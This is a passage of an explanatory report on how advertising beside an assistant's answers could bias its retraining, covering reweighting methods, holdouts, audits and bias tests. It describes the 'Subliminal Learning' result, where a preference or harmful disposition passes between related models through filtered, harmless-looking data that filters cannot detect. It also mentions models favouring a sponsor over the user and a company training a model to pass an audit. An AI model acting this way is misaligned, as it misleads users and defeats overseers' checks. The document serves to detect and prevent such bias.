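In the earlier example of two equally good suitcases, an advertisement followed 90 per cent of the answers recommending A and 10 per cent of those recommending B. Suppose the log contains 500 answers recommending each suitcase, and that the company assigned the advertisements at random with these probabilities and logged the probabilities.

As before, m is 1 if an advertisement appeared and 0 if it didn't, and r is the user's reaction. Let e be the logged probability of an advertisement. The company wants to know the average reaction if no advertisement had appeared beneath any of the n answers. It can estimate this by adding up the following over the whole log and dividing by n:

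(1 − m) × r / (1 − e)

Answers with an advertisement contribute nothing, because 1 − m is zero. An answer has no advertisement with probability 1 − e, and in that case it counts 1/(1 − e) times. The product is 1, so every answer counts once on average, however likely it was to have an advertisement. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability with which the system took the action it recorded.

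About 50 of the answers recommending A have no advertisement, and users like 25 of them. Each counts ten times. For B there are 450, of which users like 225, and each counts about 1.11 times:

A: 25 × 10 / 500 = 50%

B: 225 × 1.11 / 500 = 50%

The uncorrected figures were 68 and 52 per cent, so the weighting removes all of the false advantage. It also keeps the examples recommending each suitcase in proportion. Without the weights, a developer who trained the assistant to imitate the well-received answers that had no advertisements would have 25 examples recommending A and 225 recommending B, and the new assistant would learn to avoid A.

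The correction makes the average for A less precise. The uncorrected average used 500 ratings and had a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The corrected average uses only about 50, so its standard error is about 7 points if the developer divides by the sum of the weights. If the developer divides by 500 instead, the standard error is almost 10 points, because the number of answers without an advertisement varies by chance. The company would need about 5,700 answers recommending A to regain the original precision.

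The loss is smaller at more realistic advertising rates. In the modest example, where advertisements followed 28 and 24 per cent of the answers, the correction keeps most ratings and no weight exceeds 1.4. But the bias in that example was only 0.2 percentage points, and with 500 ratings for each suitcase, the correction would add more noise than the bias it removed. It would be worthwhile only with far more ratings, which a company is more likely to have for product recommendations in general than for one suitcase.

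If an advertisement always follows a recommendation of A, the formula fails because 1 − e is zero. The log contains no reactions to A on its own, so 70 per cent approval could mean that A is excellent or that people like the advertisement, and the developer cannot distinguish these by weighting the data. The developer could measure how advertisements affect approval of other suitcases and subtract that effect, but would have to assume that it is the same for A. Withholding even 1 per cent of advertisements at random would make the correction possible, though each answer without an advertisement would count a hundred times.

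### Why weighting whole answers is impractical

In principle, a company could apply the same method to the assistant's answers. It would weight the user's reaction to each answer by the new model's probability of giving that answer divided by the old model's probability of giving it. This would use the old model's logs to estimate how users would have rated the new model.

The weights can vary widely for long answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its fragments. Suppose an answer has 200 fragments. If the new model is 2 per cent more likely than the old one to choose each fragment, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it is 2 per cent less likely each time, the weight is about 0.02. Weights would therefore differ by a factor of about 3,000 even though the two models are nearly the same, and a few answers would dominate the average.

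Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, work around this by leaving the language model unchanged and choosing only which instruction to give it. The weights are still unstable when there are many possible instructions, so their method groups similar sentences and treats a click on one film description as evidence about others like it. They report a fivefold improvement in an experiment with a full language model, on a benchmark for generating personalised film descriptions.

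Advertisements are far simpler to randomise than the assistant's answers, because an advertisement either appears or doesn't, and the advertising system can set the probability. The answers can stay as they are, so users don't receive deliberately odd advice.

### Limiting the weights

Large weights are a problem even for advertisements, and Bottou and colleagues dealt with them by clipping. They set a maximum weight, discarded any record that exceeded it, and calculated how much the discarded records could have changed the estimate. With a maximum of 5, the developer in the suitcase example would discard every useful record about A. The range for A's approval would then run from 0 to 100 per cent, correctly showing that the remaining data are not enough to estimate it.

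The calculation also separates two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from having too few records, and the company can reduce it by collecting more. The other comes from the discarded records. More of the same data won't reduce it much, so the company has to withhold advertisements more often.

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a prediction. The developer trains a model to predict the reaction to each answer without an advertisement, then uses the weighted records to correct the prediction's average error. If g is the predicted reaction, the estimate is the average over all n answers of:

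g + (1 − m) × (r − g) / (1 − e)

Suppose the model predicts 60 per cent approval for A. Users like 25 of the 50 answers without an advertisement, where the model expected 30, so the correction is:

10 × (25 − 30) / 500 = −10 percentage points

The estimate is again 50 per cent. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Even if the model correctly predicted 50 per cent, the standard error for A would still be about 7 points, because individual reactions vary randomly.

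### Results from shops, search engines and simulations

Most of the evidence that weighting works comes from recommender systems. People mostly rate films they like, so Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, built a complete table of film ratings and revealed about 5 per cent of it, favouring high ratings. They then compared two sets of predictions. One wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other wrongly gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars respectively. Estimates from the unweighted ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look more accurate, while the weighted estimates matched the true errors.

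The researchers also tested the method on real ratings. Yahoo had collected more than 300,000 ratings of songs that people chose for themselves, along with a smaller set for randomly chosen songs. Training with weights almost halved the average squared error on the random songs, from 1.89 to 0.99. In a simulated online shop, 290 people rated coats they had looked at and coats picked at random, and the error fell by only 9 per cent. The researchers didn't know the true probabilities in either case, so they estimated them. For the coats, they used details about the shopper and the coat, including whether the shop had promoted it. Rough estimates may be good enough, since even very poor estimates gave better results than no correction in the film simulation.

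In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) corrected for people's tendency to click on results near the top of a page. If people look at the eighth result only a fifth as often as the first, a click on it counts five times as much. To estimate how often people look at each position, they needed only a small pilot in which they randomly moved lower results to the top, and the rest of the traffic could come from the ordinary system. The method was robust in tests with artificial clicks and substantially improved a working search engine. A company could randomise advertisements for a small share of users and apply what it learned to the rest, provided they reacted in the same way.

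*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) extends weighting to repeatedly retrained systems. Each rating gets a weight based on how likely the model version in use at the time was to recommend that item, which is one reason to log the version. In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, weighting reduced the average squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best of the other corrections reached 1.90. The method's guarantee requires that people's tastes stay constant and that every item has some chance of being recommended to every user at some point.

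The weights also made users' recommendations less alike in one simulated environment but more alike in another, where training on random data also made them more alike. So a correction can improve accuracy without making recommendations vary more between users. All this evidence comes from simulations. The weights correct for what the system recommended but not for the advertisement beside it, so an assistant with a constant advertising effect would still need randomised advertisements.

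### Logs without randomisation

Companies often avoid random choices because some of them will be bad. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) studies translation systems, which typically show only the translation they rank as most probable. The logged probability is then always 1, so in theory there is nothing to reweight.

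The researchers could still improve a translation system using logs without random choices. They took a system trained on other kinds of text, had it translate TED talks from German into English, and trained it on scores for its own translations. Its BLEU score rose from 22.8 to 24.8. Logs with random choices led to almost the same improvement. The researchers suggest that variety in the sentences had a similar effect to randomisation. The same phrase appears in many contexts and gets different translations, so the system can learn which one works best.

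Without safeguards, a system trained with this method can appear to improve just by making every logged translation more probable, including the bad ones. Lawrence and Riezler analyse this and related failures in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017). An assistant that learned this way would repeat its predecessor's recommendations, including any preference for suitcase A.

An assistant's logs also contain natural variation in whether an advertisement appears. An advertisement may be missing because the seller's budget ran out or because it arrived too late. Late arrivals are especially useful for comparison because server delays have little to do with the quality of the advertised product. They aren't a perfect substitute for randomisation, since slow responses may be more common in long conversations, whose users may give different ratings.

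But the translation results are weak evidence that natural variety can remove a commercial bias. The scores came from comparing each translation with a reference translation, so nothing like an advertisement affected them. The experiment showed that a system can learn from fair ratings without randomisation, but it did not test the unfair ratings that a company trying to correct for advertising has to start with.

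### Uses with language models

Researchers have begun to apply these corrections to reward models. Wang and colleagues propose a method that accounts for users who like an answer but don't react to it. They treat each record as belonging to one of four groups, according to whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act. They know a record's group only when the user acts, for example by copying the text. For the other records, one model estimates the chance that the user liked the answer, another estimates the chance that the user was inclined to act, and the two are trained together. The method is unbiased if these estimates are right.

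The method's weakness is that both estimates come from the text and the recorded reaction. If users copy 30 per cent of answers of a certain kind, they might like 60 per cent and copy half of those, or like 30 per cent and copy them all. The copying rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so the result depends on the models' assumptions. If an advertisement made people less likely to press thumbs-up, the method could wrongly count this as dislike of the answer. Randomly withholding advertisements would provide direct evidence of the difference they make to reactions.

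Neither this work nor that of Kiyohara and colleagues involves advertisements beside an assistant's answers, and no published work appears to use logged advertising probabilities to correct an assistant's ratings. The obstacles are probably practical, since the statistical methods are decades old and the advertising industry already runs comparable systems on a huge scale.

### Ad-free plans are not a holdout group

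People on ChatGPT's ad-free plans can't serve as a holdout group, because they chose those plans and differ from free users in other ways. Bottou and colleagues use a study of kidney stones to show how misleading such a comparison can be. A less invasive treatment succeeded in 83 per cent of cases and open surgery in 78 per cent, yet surgery did better for both small stones (93 against 87 per cent) and large ones (73 against 69 per cent). The less invasive treatment looked better overall because doctors used it mostly for small stones, which are easier to treat.

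The company can correct for differences between subscribers and free users by estimating how likely each user was to choose an ad-free plan and weighting the ratings accordingly, as Schnabel and colleagues did with ratings of songs and coats. But this corrects only for differences the company has recorded. A dislike of being sold things, which no log contains, could easily affect both a user's choice of plan and their rating of a suitcase recommendation.

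### When effects carry over

Weighting treats each answer as separate, but users remember what they have seen. Someone who saw a suitcase advertisement on Monday may ask about the brand on Tuesday, when the company happens to withhold the advertisement. The log would record Tuesday's conversation as free of advertising, even though Monday's advertisement prompted the question.

Bottou and colleagues randomised individual pages without regard to who was viewing them, and asked what would have happened if users and advertisers had not reacted to the change. Leaving out these later reactions is reasonable for predicting clicks on a search page, but for an assistant they are among the effects that most need measuring.

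An advertisement may also only bring forward something the user would have done anyway. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) examined this possibility in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, using 432 experiments on Google's network, where campaigns raised visits to the advertiser's site by a median of 17 per cent. If an advertisement leads someone to return to an assistant on Wednesday instead of Friday, a developer who counts return visits within three days could wrongly credit the answer for that visit.

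Another difficulty arises when one answer can affect the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user gets three answers about suitcase A, each with a 90 per cent chance of an advertisement. If the company draws separately for each answer, the chance that all three are free of advertisements is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so a conversation without advertisements would have a weight of 1,000. If the company drew once for the whole conversation, the weight would stay at ten.

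Assigning users to groups, rather than answers or conversations, and keeping them there for months separates the groups most cleanly. The company then has fewer independent observations, because it learns less from a hundred ratings by one person than from one rating each by a hundred people. Even this doesn't isolate the groups completely. When a seller's advertisements don't reach the holdout group, the seller has more money left to spend on other users, who may then see more advertising than usual.

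### What holdouts and logs cost

Keeping 1 per cent of typical users free of advertisements would cost about 1 per cent of advertising revenue, or less if advertisers spent the money on other users. OpenAI's advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by August 2026, so the cost would be up to $10 million a year. That seems affordable for a company of its size, but the cost would grow with advertising revenue, and the benefit would be hard to see in the company's accounts.

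Advertisers' experiments suggest that companies keep holdout groups small even when they have a direct interest in the results. Equal groups give the most precise comparison, but in 25 Yahoo experiments cited in *Ghost Ads*, the holdout group contained only a third of users on average. In another case, the advertiser wanted a holdout of less than 2 per cent. *Ghost Ads* also notes that the effects of advertising are so small compared with the ordinary variation in sales that a useful experiment may need more than ten million weekly observations of individuals. Ratings of an assistant's answers vary less than sales, but users rate few of those answers.

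Collecting this data also creates privacy risks. Companies try to separate chats from users' identities before training, but a long-term holdout requires them to track which group each user is in. The logged probabilities can reveal personal information too. If an assistant selects advertisements partly based on past chats, a high probability for a baby clothes advertisement may disclose a pregnancy that the current conversation doesn't mention.

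A company could reduce the risk by deleting the seller's name and storing only whether an advertisement appeared and with what probability. This would be enough to calculate the weights and correct the ratings, but the company could no longer check whether a particular seller's advertisements had changed what the assistant recommends.

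## How to keep revenue out of training and test whether it got in

Correcting a biased log takes randomised advertisements, careful records and a great many ratings. Leaving every conversation that carried an advertisement out of training would be simpler and would help, but it blocks only some of the ways revenue can influence a new model. A company has to test the model itself to find out whether revenue influenced it in other ways.

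### Four preventive measures

| Measure | What it keeps out | What can still get in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding monetized conversations | Reactions to an advertisement on the screen | Effects of advertisements seen earlier, and changes in who uses the service | Most of the data on shopping |
| Labelling every record with its advertising conditions | Nothing by itself, but the developer can then separate the advertisement's effect from the answer's | Effects that nobody recorded | A link between the advertising and chat records, with some risk to privacy |
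| Barring business measures from rewards and from the choice of model version | Clicks, purchases, upgrades and return visits | Thumbs-up ratings that an advertisement affected | Some real evidence of usefulness |
| Collecting ratings from people who see no advertisements | Reactions to an advertisement on the screen | Brand preferences that the raters already had | Raters' pay or lost advertising revenue |

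Excluding every conversation that contains an advertisement removes a larger share of the data than the share of responses with advertisements, because one advertisement disqualifies the whole conversation. Robinson found advertisements on about 13 per cent of ChatGPT's responses. If they appeared independently, about half of all conversations with five responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.87⁵). At the 26 per cent that SE Ranking found for commercial prompts, the figure would be 78 per cent. The remaining conversations would also underrepresent recommendations of suitcases like A, which usually had an advertisement beneath them.

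Removing the advertisement but keeping the user's reply causes a different problem. Wu and Bao point out that the reply then refers to something that is no longer there, and a model trained on it may learn to invent information. They were discussing advertisements written into the answer. In ChatGPT, the same problem arises even if nothing is removed, because a separate advertisement, like the one for hot sauce in the earlier example, was never part of the text.

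Labelling lets the developer keep all of these records. In the earlier model of a user's reaction, r = q(x) + λm + noise, the bias arose because the reward model never received m, which records whether an advertisement appeared. If the developer supplies m during training, the reward model can learn the quality of the answer and the effect of the advertisement separately. The developer then sets m to zero whenever the reward model scores a new answer:

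s(x, m=0) = q(x)

For the two suitcases, the reward model would learn that users like each recommendation 50 per cent of the time without an advertisement, and the false advantage would disappear. Like weighting, this method works only if the log has enough answers recommending A without an advertisement.

Wu and Bao also suggest tagging sponsored text in the model's input and recording the sources of each fragment of an answer, so that auditors can trace what came from a sponsor. ChatGPT's advertisements are separate from its answers, so this record would list no sponsored sources, and a useful label would also have to describe the advertisements on the screen.

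Barring business measures deals with the most direct signals, but someone has to decide which measures count as business measures. Revenue and clicks clearly do. Return visits are harder to classify, because people also come back to an assistant that helps them. A developer could keep return visits out of the reward and the release decision and still use them to find problems, for example by investigating why a group of users stopped returning. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes that regulators require strict separation between the teams that optimise advertising and the teams that align models. This would make deliberate influence harder. But if the separation extended to records, the alignment team would not know which ratings came from screens with advertisements, so it could not exclude or correct them. It would need the advertising team to at least label whether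 each rating came from such a screen.

The cleanest ratings come from people who see no advertisements. These already include Plus and Pro subscribers, free users who accepted fewer messages to avoid advertisements, and people in countries where the programme has not started. These groups differ from ordinary free users, so a randomly chosen holdout group or paid raters would be better. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Where that is still true, a user's past chats can't influence both the answer and the advertisement, so even ratings given beside an advertisement have one less source of confounding.

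If a developer could adopt only one of the four, labelling seems the best choice. It sacrifices little data, and the developer needs the labels to exclude conversations, find the ad-free ratings and check the result.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec covers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, prohibits them from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". This rule covers what the models pursue but not the data they learn from. It has the highest level of authority in the document, so neither users nor businesses that build on the models can override it. In the document's example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading. The approved answer compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough, while the answer that breaks the rule tells the user to upgrade.

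The rule doesn't prevent a business from promoting its own goods. In another example, OpenAI approves of an agent following a shop's instruction to steer customers towards the shop's products when a customer asks for a competitor's product.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rule as a commitment about the company's intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Whether time on site is "non-beneficial" is a matter of judgement, so a team that believed return visits were good for users could reward them without breaking the commitment, even if advertisements caused some of those visits.

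On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same fundamental order of authority. The ban on pursuing revenue therefore probably survives in some form.

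Even a strict version would not prevent an unintended bias, because a model can recommend suitcase A too often without having revenue as a goal. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. It would presumably treat a learned preference for advertisers the same way, if it found one. But the tests it published with its explanation use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible, so they could catch an assistant that pushes people to upgrade, but not one that recommends a suitcase in 22 per cent of answers instead of 20.

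OpenAI also deliberately leaves the details of its training methods out of the Model Spec, so a rule about advertising and training data would belong elsewhere. No developer appears to have published such a rule.

### Why deleting brand names may not be enough

A developer could try to keep the monetized conversations and delete the names of products and sellers. The nearest evidence on this comes from a study of advertising systems. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft had two models judge whether an advertisement suits a search. One was GPT-4o, and the other was a version of the smaller Qwen-7B trained for the task on 700,000 labelled examples. The researchers took 2,000 pairs of searches and retail advertisements from real logs and replaced the seller's name with each of six retailers' names,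 changing nothing else. Both models' judgements changed with the name, and one well-known retailer generally did best.

When the researchers hid company names from Qwen, its accuracy fell on searches for a particular company but hardly changed on other searches. GPT-4o lost no overall accuracy, although they ran that experiment only once. An assistant trained on text without company names would likewise be worse at answering questions about a particular company, such as whether a certain maker's wheels last.

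They also tried changing Qwen's training data. Removing some of the favoured retailer's examples at random did not reduce its advantage, but rebalancing the examples by label did. This is plausible because random removal leaves the proportion of each label roughly unchanged. If 90 of a retailer's 100 examples are labelled "relevant", removing half at random leaves about 45 out of 50. Similarly, a developer who randomly removed some conversations about advertised suitcases could leave the association between those suitcases and good ratings intact.

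Even with names deleted, a description can still identify a product. "The 2.1-kilogram polycarbonate case with the ten-year guarantee" may fit only one suitcase, and a model could learn to favour that description and match it to the brand later. Deleting names also wouldn't remove a general bias towards suggesting purchases, since an assistant can suggest a new mattress to a tired user without naming a maker.

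### Preferences that filters can't see

A preference can sometimes pass from one model to another through text unrelated to that preference. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a list of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a copy without the instruction did not have this effect.

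Cloud and colleagues found similar effects with other animals, and with computer code and mathematical reasoning in place of numbers. They also found that a harmful disposition could spread from one model to another. They trained one model to behave badly, filtered its mathematical reasoning, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model gave harmful answers to almost 10 per cent of open-ended questions, although the filtered examples looked harmless.

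The main limit is that the two models have to be closely related. The effect mostly vanished when the teacher and student had different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, apparently because both started training from the same parameters. The researchers also proved that when two models share a starting point, a small enough training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, can't move the student further from the teacher and will generally move it closer. So the signal seems to depend on how a particular network is arranged rather than on any meaning hidden in the numbers, which means a filter that looks for brands would not detect it.

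This matters for commercial bias because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on synthetic text from older models. If one of those models had developed a preference for advertisers, and GPT-6 Astra had started from closely related parameters, GPT-6 Astra could have acquired the preference even from text about chemistry. OpenAI has not published how the models are related. A model trained from scratch would probably not acquire a preference this way.

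The experiment also made transmission much more likely than ordinary retraining would. The teacher's preference for owls was strong and deliberate, and all of the student's fine-tuning data came from the teacher. A two-point preference for a suitcase, in text that was a small part of the training data, might leave no detectable trace. A cautious developer could still generate its synthetic text with a model that predates the advertising, or with an unrelated one.

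### Testing a new model for commercial bias

None of these measures is certain to work, so the developer needs to test the finished model. Suppose a developer is about to replace its assistant. Before looking at any results, it lists products whose sellers advertised beside the old assistant's answers. It pairs each product with one whose seller did not advertise there, matching them on price, reviews, age and how often the old model recommended them. It then writes several thousand realistic shopping questions and gives them to both the old and new models, with memory and advertisements switched off.

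The company also trains a comparison model in the same way as the new one, but without the monetized logs. To keep the amount of data equal, it replaces them with ad-free conversations on the same subjects. Imagine these results:

| Model | Recommends the advertised product | Recommends the similar product |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 18% | 18% |
| New model | 22% | 19% |
| Comparison model, trained without monetized logs | 20% | 19% |

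*The figures are invented.*

The advertised products gained four percentage points between the old and new models, but the similar products gained one, so something other than advertising probably affected both. Subtracting that one point leaves three. The comparison model, which never learned from monetized conversations, still recommends the advertised products in 20 per cent of answers, so those conversations account for only two of the three points. The remaining point must have another cause, such as an improvement in the products.

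To detect a difference between 20 and 22 per cent, the company needs a lot of answers. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.20 and 0.22:

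n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

The company would need about 13,000 answers for the two models, and would still miss a real two-point bias one time in five. The number rises quickly as the difference gets smaller:

| Rates to tell apart | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 20% and 24% | 1,700 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 |
| 50% and 50.5% | 157,000 |

The last row is the modest advertising example from earlier, in which one round of retraining moved a suitcase's share by half a point. A company with its own model could test for a shift that small, but the test would be expensive for anyone else. An outsider without a comparison model must compare two changes instead of two rates, which roughly doubles the number of answers needed in each group. Detecting an extra two-point rise for advertisers would take about 12,800 answers in each of four groups, or about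 51,000 in all.

These figures assume that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are correlated. If an auditor asks 100 questions 65 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the 6,500 answers contain about as much information as 880 independent ones. Putting the same questions to both models recovers part of the loss, because a question that makes one model more likely to recommend a particular suitcase will usually do the same to the other. Even then, adding questions is better than adding repeats.

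Testing 100 products separately at a 5 per cent threshold would make about five appear biased by chance. Dividing the threshold by 100 would fix this, but each product would then need about 15,500 answers per group. It makes more sense to test all the advertised products together first and look at individual sellers only if there is an overall rise.

A bias that affects only a few people, such as the impulsive buyers imagined earlier, who make up 2 per cent of users, is especially hard to detect in an average. If a model recommended the advertised suitcase to those buyers in 40 per cent of answers instead of 20, the overall rate would rise by 0.4 percentage points. Detecting that rise would take about 158,000 answers per group. A tester who knew how those buyers write, and imitated them, would need about 80 per group. Varying who seems to be asking is therefore a much better use of effort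 than repeating the same generic question.

### What can mislead the test

Sellers often advertise when they have something new to sell. A suitcase maker that has just fixed its wheels may start a campaign in the same month, and a later AI model should recommend its suitcases more often. A test that compared only the old and new AI models would count this as bias. Matching suitcases on price and last year's reviews wouldn't help, because the wheels were fixed after those reviews.

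News coverage has a similar effect, because a new model usually learns from more recent web text than its predecessor did, including any reviews and articles that the campaign attracted. Older brand preferences from web text are less of a problem, since both models have them and they mostly cancel when the two are compared. They become a problem if the new model learns from a different mix of web pages, or if its training makes it more likely to name the most famous brand every time.

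The comparison model accounts for most of this because it learns from the same web text and product news. But even models trained on identical data can differ slightly because of random choices during training. Collecting more answers from one model of each type won't show whether a two-point gap between them is larger than that variation, so the company would have to train several of each type and compare the averages.

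Outsiders can't do this, but they can compare earlier advertisers with sellers who started advertising too late to affect the logs. If the logs ended in June, a campaign that began in August can't have influenced them. If the August advertisers' products gained as much in the new model as those of sellers who had advertised all spring, the cause would probably be something advertisers have in common, such as being growing companies or selling newer products. A larger gain for the spring advertisers would be better evidence of a bias from the logs. Outsiders need to know when the logs end to make this comparison, and companies don't routinely publish that date.

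### Brand preferences measured so far

Researchers have found that language models favour some brands and sometimes put a sponsor's interests ahead of the user's. None of the published measurements can show that retraining on monetized logs causes this.

The Microsoft experiment is the closest example. Wang and colleagues changed only the seller's name, so they can be fairly confident that the name caused the difference. They also traced part of one retailer's advantage to the labels in Qwen's training data, which supports the general claim that slanted labels can teach a model to favour a company. But those labels recorded whether an advertisement matched a search, not how users reacted to advice. The researchers didn't control GPT-4o's training data, so the source of its preference is unknown. The results also did not strictly follow popularity, so fame alone doesn't explain them.

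If the models that match advertisements to ChatGPT conversations have similar preferences, ads for well-known sellers will appear beneath answers more often than the sellers' relevance or bids justify. Their products would then be advertised at a different rate from their rivals', and a reward model needs that difference to learn a brand preference from the ratings.

The measurements described earlier are less direct tests of whether revenue got into training. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* found a narrow choice of e-commerce brands, but fame on the web could explain that just as well as advertising in the assistant. The repeated shopping questions from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are most useful for measuring how much recommendations vary by chance. The models that recommended the more expensive sponsored flight had been nudged to do so, which is good evidence of a conflict of interest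 when an operator asks the model to favor a sponsor. It doesn't show what the same models would recommend with no sponsor in the instructions, which is where a preference learned from logs would appear.

### Outside audits

Critics of advertising in assistants have called for independent audits, but most of their proposals target deliberate influence. dfewer wants the law to require companies to keep the system that writes answers architecturally separate from the one that selects advertisements, undergo independent audits, and let outsiders verify that answers are independent of advertising. dfewer also notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company audits that independence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recommends regular independent audits of AI advertising systems and an explicit ban on paid influence over responses.

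An auditor who checked only ChatGPT's architecture could miss a bias that came in through the ratings. A ban on paid influence might not cover that bias, since no one would have paid for it. An audit for accidental bias would have to examine which conversations and reactions went into training, which figures the company used to choose between versions of the model, and what the finished model recommends.

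Regulators have come closest to this with the European Union's form on training data, which revealed that OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations. No regulator appears to require a developer to exclude monetized conversations, label them, or disclose whether it trained on reactions to them. Regulators could learn much of what is missing by adding two questions to the European form: whether the training data included conversations that carried advertisements, and whether clicks, purchases, upgrades or return visits affected the rewards or the choice of model.

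A full audit usually wouldn't require training a second large model from scratch, which developers would probably consider too expensive. If the monetized logs entered only during fine-tuning and preference learning, the company could start from the same base model and repeat only those stages. It could also run the comparison on a smaller model first, although a weaker model might not learn a pattern that a stronger one would.

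Testing the model raises less serious privacy concerns than handing over logs, because an auditor can submit questions and receive the answers, or only the counts, without reading anyone's conversations. The company could supply the list of advertised products and the campaign dates under a confidentiality agreement. Developers might also reasonably worry about false accusations, since a test with a 5 per cent significance threshold would flag one unbiased model in 20. Requiring a second test with new questions would reduce this to about one in 400, provided the first result came from chance variation in the answers and not from a flaw in the test's design. New questions would also make it harder for a company to train a model to pass.

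Researchers without access to a company's data can record what its current model recommends as a baseline. They would need thousands of answers to fixed questions, each recorded with the date, country, subscription plan and any advertisement on the screen. They have to collect these while the model is available, because companies withdraw old versions and outsiders cannot query them afterwards.
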